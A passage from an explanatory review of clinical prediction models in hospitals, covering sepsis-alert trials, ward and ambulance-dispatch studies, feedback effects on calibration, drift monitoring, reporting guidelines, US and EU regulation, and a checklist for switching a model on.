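The model makes a new prediction every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Hospitals can greatly reduce the number of alerts by silencing repeats for, say, eight hours after the first, but most of the remaining alerts are still false. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using version 1, compared with 95 on version 2.

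### Trials in emergency departments

An accurate model can have little effect on care. The MARS-ED trial in Maastricht, the Netherlands, tested a model that estimates the risk of death within 31 days from age, sex and early blood tests. The model's AUROC was 0.88 to 0.98 at three other hospitals, according to *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED) study protocol*. ReachMD reports that the AUROC was 0.84 in the trial and that doctors changed the treatment plan for only 1 of the 644 patients whose scores they saw. Admissions, length of stay and ICU use were similar with and without the scores.

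The doctors saw the score after they had examined the patient and made a preliminary plan. By then they probably knew who was very ill, and a doctor can't tell from a patient's risk of death within a month what to do differently. The result is little evidence of whether the same score would help a triage nurse, who has to decide before anyone has a plan.

Sepsis alerts call for a specific action, and two randomised trials in EDs found that they speeded it up. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review, gives the results:

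- In a US trial of 598 patients with sepsis, an alert combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 without the alert. The pharmacist may have mattered as much as the model.
- In a Thai trial of 574 patients, 68.4% received antibiotics within an hour with the alert and 60.1% without it. The median time fell by only four minutes, from 50 to 46, although the model had an AUROC of 0.93. A department that is already fast has little time left to save.

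Other sepsis trials have had conflicting results. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes one by Shimabukuro and colleagues, in which stays were shorter and fewer patients died, and another by Scott and colleagues, who found no material effect.

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of a model that helps decide which patient gets the next ambulance. The trial covered 1,245 situations in which at least two lower-priority patients were waiting. Dispatchers sent the first ambulance to the patient who turned out to have the highest NEWS2 score in 68.3% of cases with the model and 62.5% without it, or about one more correct choice in every 17 situations. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), and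 the trial stopped short of its planned 1,500 situations so that one of the researchers could finish a doctoral thesis. The trial measured whether dispatchers chose the sicker patient, but not whether patients recovered better.

### Trials on hospital wards

There is too little randomised evidence to tell whether prediction models change the number of deaths among patients outside intensive care. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, searched for trials until July 2026 and found six that they could combine for mortality, with 13,716 observations across several kinds of monitoring. Compared with standard care, prediction models had an odds ratio for death of 1.22, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 2.31. If 5% of patients die under standard care, that interval corresponds to between 3.1% and 10.8% dying with a model.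 The odds ratio for ICU transfer was 0.95, also with a wide interval. Yin and colleagues rate their confidence in all these comparisons as very low.

Some individual trials are more encouraging. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) tested alerts that told doctors which patients' electrocardiograms suggested a high risk of death. The trial randomised 15,965 hospital patients and met its primary outcome. Another system, CONCERN, calculates a patient's risk every hour from how often and when nurses check on them, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. Its trial randomised whole hospital units and reported a risk of death about a third lower in the units that used it. Yin and colleagues excluded hazard ratios, the measure used in the CONCERN trial, from their main mortality analysis.

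*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the published protocol for a stepped-wedge trial in South Korea. Every ward eventually gets the system, but in random order, so researchers can compare wards that have it with wards that don't have it yet. This separates the effect of the model from other changes over the same months.

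### Why before-and-after results are weaker

Many of the best-known successes did not come from randomised trials. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis model, monitored 590,736 patients at five US hospitals. The main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the model had flagged before they received antibiotics. After statistical adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among those whose alert was confirmed later or not at all.

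Every patient in that comparison had an alert, so it measures the effect of a quick response, not the effect of the model. Clinicians may also respond faster when the signs of sepsis are clear, or when the ward is quiet enough for all patients to get better care. Adjustment can remove only the differences that appear in the records.

Sepsis deaths fell by 1.9 percentage points after a hospital system introduced COMPOSER, a sepsis model that alerts ED nurses, according to *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine*. But hospitals often improve their sepsis care in other ways at the same time, which can also reduce deaths. Verma and colleagues found that mortality fell after another warning system was introduced, but when they also accounted for the change in a comparison group, the estimate became too imprecise to rule out no effect.

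### When a warning prevents the outcome

An accurate model can look wrong when staff respond to its alarms and prevent the outcomes it predicted. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same measurements, and 30% of them will deteriorate unless staff treat them early. The model correctly estimates a 30% risk, which is above the hospital's 20% alarm threshold, so staff treat all of them early. Treatment prevents half of the cases, so 150 patients deteriorate instead of 300, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

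| Period | Risk estimate | Do staff get an alarm? | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model goes live | 30% | No | 300 |
| First year of use | 30% | Yes | 150 |
| After retraining on the first year's records | 15% | No | 300 |
| After retraining again | 30% | Yes | 150 |

In the first year, the model works as intended but seems to overestimate risk by a factor of two, because its alarms prompt treatment that prevents some patients from deteriorating. Retraining on that year's data lowers the estimated risk to 15%, so the alarms stop and 150 more patients deteriorate. Adjusting only the intercept would cause the same harm. The old records already reflected the effects of ordinary treatment, but the new data also reflect the effects of the model's alarms.

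Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. If an alarm prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient may then meet the Sepsis-3 definition, and the alarm counts as correct even if there was no infection. The researchers who tested version 2 of Epic's model acknowledge this risk. Sepsis rates stayed close to historical ones after the switch to version 2, which is reassuring, but all four health systems had already used version 1 alerts, so the historical rates may contain the same distortion.

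There is no standard solution, but hospitals have a few ways to limit the problem:

- They can keep calculating scores for a random group of patients without showing them to staff, as the Swedish trial did in its control group. Those records show what happens without the alarm. This is hard to justify once a trial has shown that the alarm saves lives.
- They can compare patients just above the threshold with patients just below it. The two groups are almost equally ill, but only one sets off alarms, so a difference in outcomes is probably due to the response. Gallo and colleagues used this approach for a deterioration alert and estimated that fewer patients near the threshold needed an escalation in care.
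- They can record every alarm and what staff did next. Without this record, nobody can tell a prevented death from a false alarm.

### Drift, and what to monitor

A model's performance can also drift because patients, treatments or record-keeping change. The COVID-19 pandemic caused sudden drift. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from version 1 of Epic's model, at most one per patient per day.

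| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and flagging more of them may have been correct. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. Either way, nurses had to answer 43% more alerts during a crisis, from a system built around bacterial infections. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained.

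Some warning signs appear much sooner than others:

| What to monitor | What a change may mean | How soon it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each input that is missing or late | A broken data connection or a new testing policy | Hours to days |
| Alarms per day and per 100 patients | A different case mix, or a fault in the inputs | Days |
| Share of alarms that staff answer, and how fast | Alarm fatigue or too few staff | Weeks |
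| Observed and expected outcomes | Poor calibration, or alarms that prevent the outcome | Months |
| Patients with the outcome whom the model missed | Lower sensitivity, perhaps in one group | Months |

Calibration takes the longest to test because outcomes are rare. If a model predicts 20 deaths a month, chance alone could produce anywhere from about 11 to 29. A true rate 30% higher than predicted would mean about 26 deaths, which is within that range. Over six months the model would predict 120 deaths, with a chance range of about 99 to 141. The same 30% excess would then mean about 156 deaths, a clear warning that the predictions are too low.

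The Swedish dispatch trial shows that a model may need retraining during a trial. An independent committee regularly checked how well the risk scores matched the patients' later NEWS2 scores. The researchers retrained the model in December 2021, after the committee saw signs that its performance might be getting worse, and again in June 2024, when a second site joined. By contrast, Dutta and colleagues found no drift when they calculated the AUROC every week, but they followed the model for less than six months.

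### Reporting guidelines and regulation

The TRIPOD+AI guideline lists what researchers should report about how they built and tested a model, including the patients, the handling of missing data, and calibration. PROBAST+AI helps readers judge whether flaws in the analysis or in the choice of patients, inputs or outcome could have biased the results. Under DECIDE-AI, which covers small early studies in live care, researchers should report who used the system, how they were trained, how often they followed its advice, and what errors and harms occurred.

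Following these guidelines makes a study easier to judge, though it doesn't improve the model. Published studies often leave out items in the guidelines, including calibration. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of ED sepsis models, and only three measured what happened to patients or their care.

The law sets separate minimum requirements. In the United States, some decision support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. But the Food and Drug Administration's 2022 guidance treats software that raises an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis as a device. In a January 2026 revision, the agency relaxed its approach to some software that gives a single recommendation. A hospital shouldn't assume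 that this change covers urgent alarms, which leave staff little time to check the model's reasoning.

The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it triages emergency patients, prioritises ambulances or is part of a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs and allow for human oversight. The Act originally applied these duties from August 2026 for triage systems and August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed later dates, so hospitals need to check the version now in force. Even if a model complies with the Act, a hospital still needs to test it on its own patients.

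### What to ask for before switching a model on

A hospital should ask the supplier or its own research team for:

1. A written statement of the decision the model supports, the moment of prediction, and what staff should do when an alarm appears.
2. Results from hospitals that supplied no training data, with a separate figure for each one.
3. A silent run on the hospital's own live data, long enough to include at least 100 patients with the outcome. It should report calibration, sensitivity, positive predictive value and net benefit at the planned threshold, including patients for whom the model had no usable score.
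4. The expected number of alarms per shift, and the agreement of the staff who will answer them.
5. The share of patients whom the model flags before staff have already acted.
6. Results for groups of patients, with confidence intervals.
7. A controlled trial of the model together with the response to its alarms, or a plan to run one during the introduction.
8. A monitoring plan that names who can switch the model off, and how staff will work without it.

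How much testing a model needs depends on how staff will use it. If its alarm only prompts a nurse to repeat vital signs, a good silent run and a supervised pilot may be enough. If staff will use low risk estimates to let patients wait longer or go home, the hospital should require a controlled trial first, because a missed patient would then get less care than without the model.
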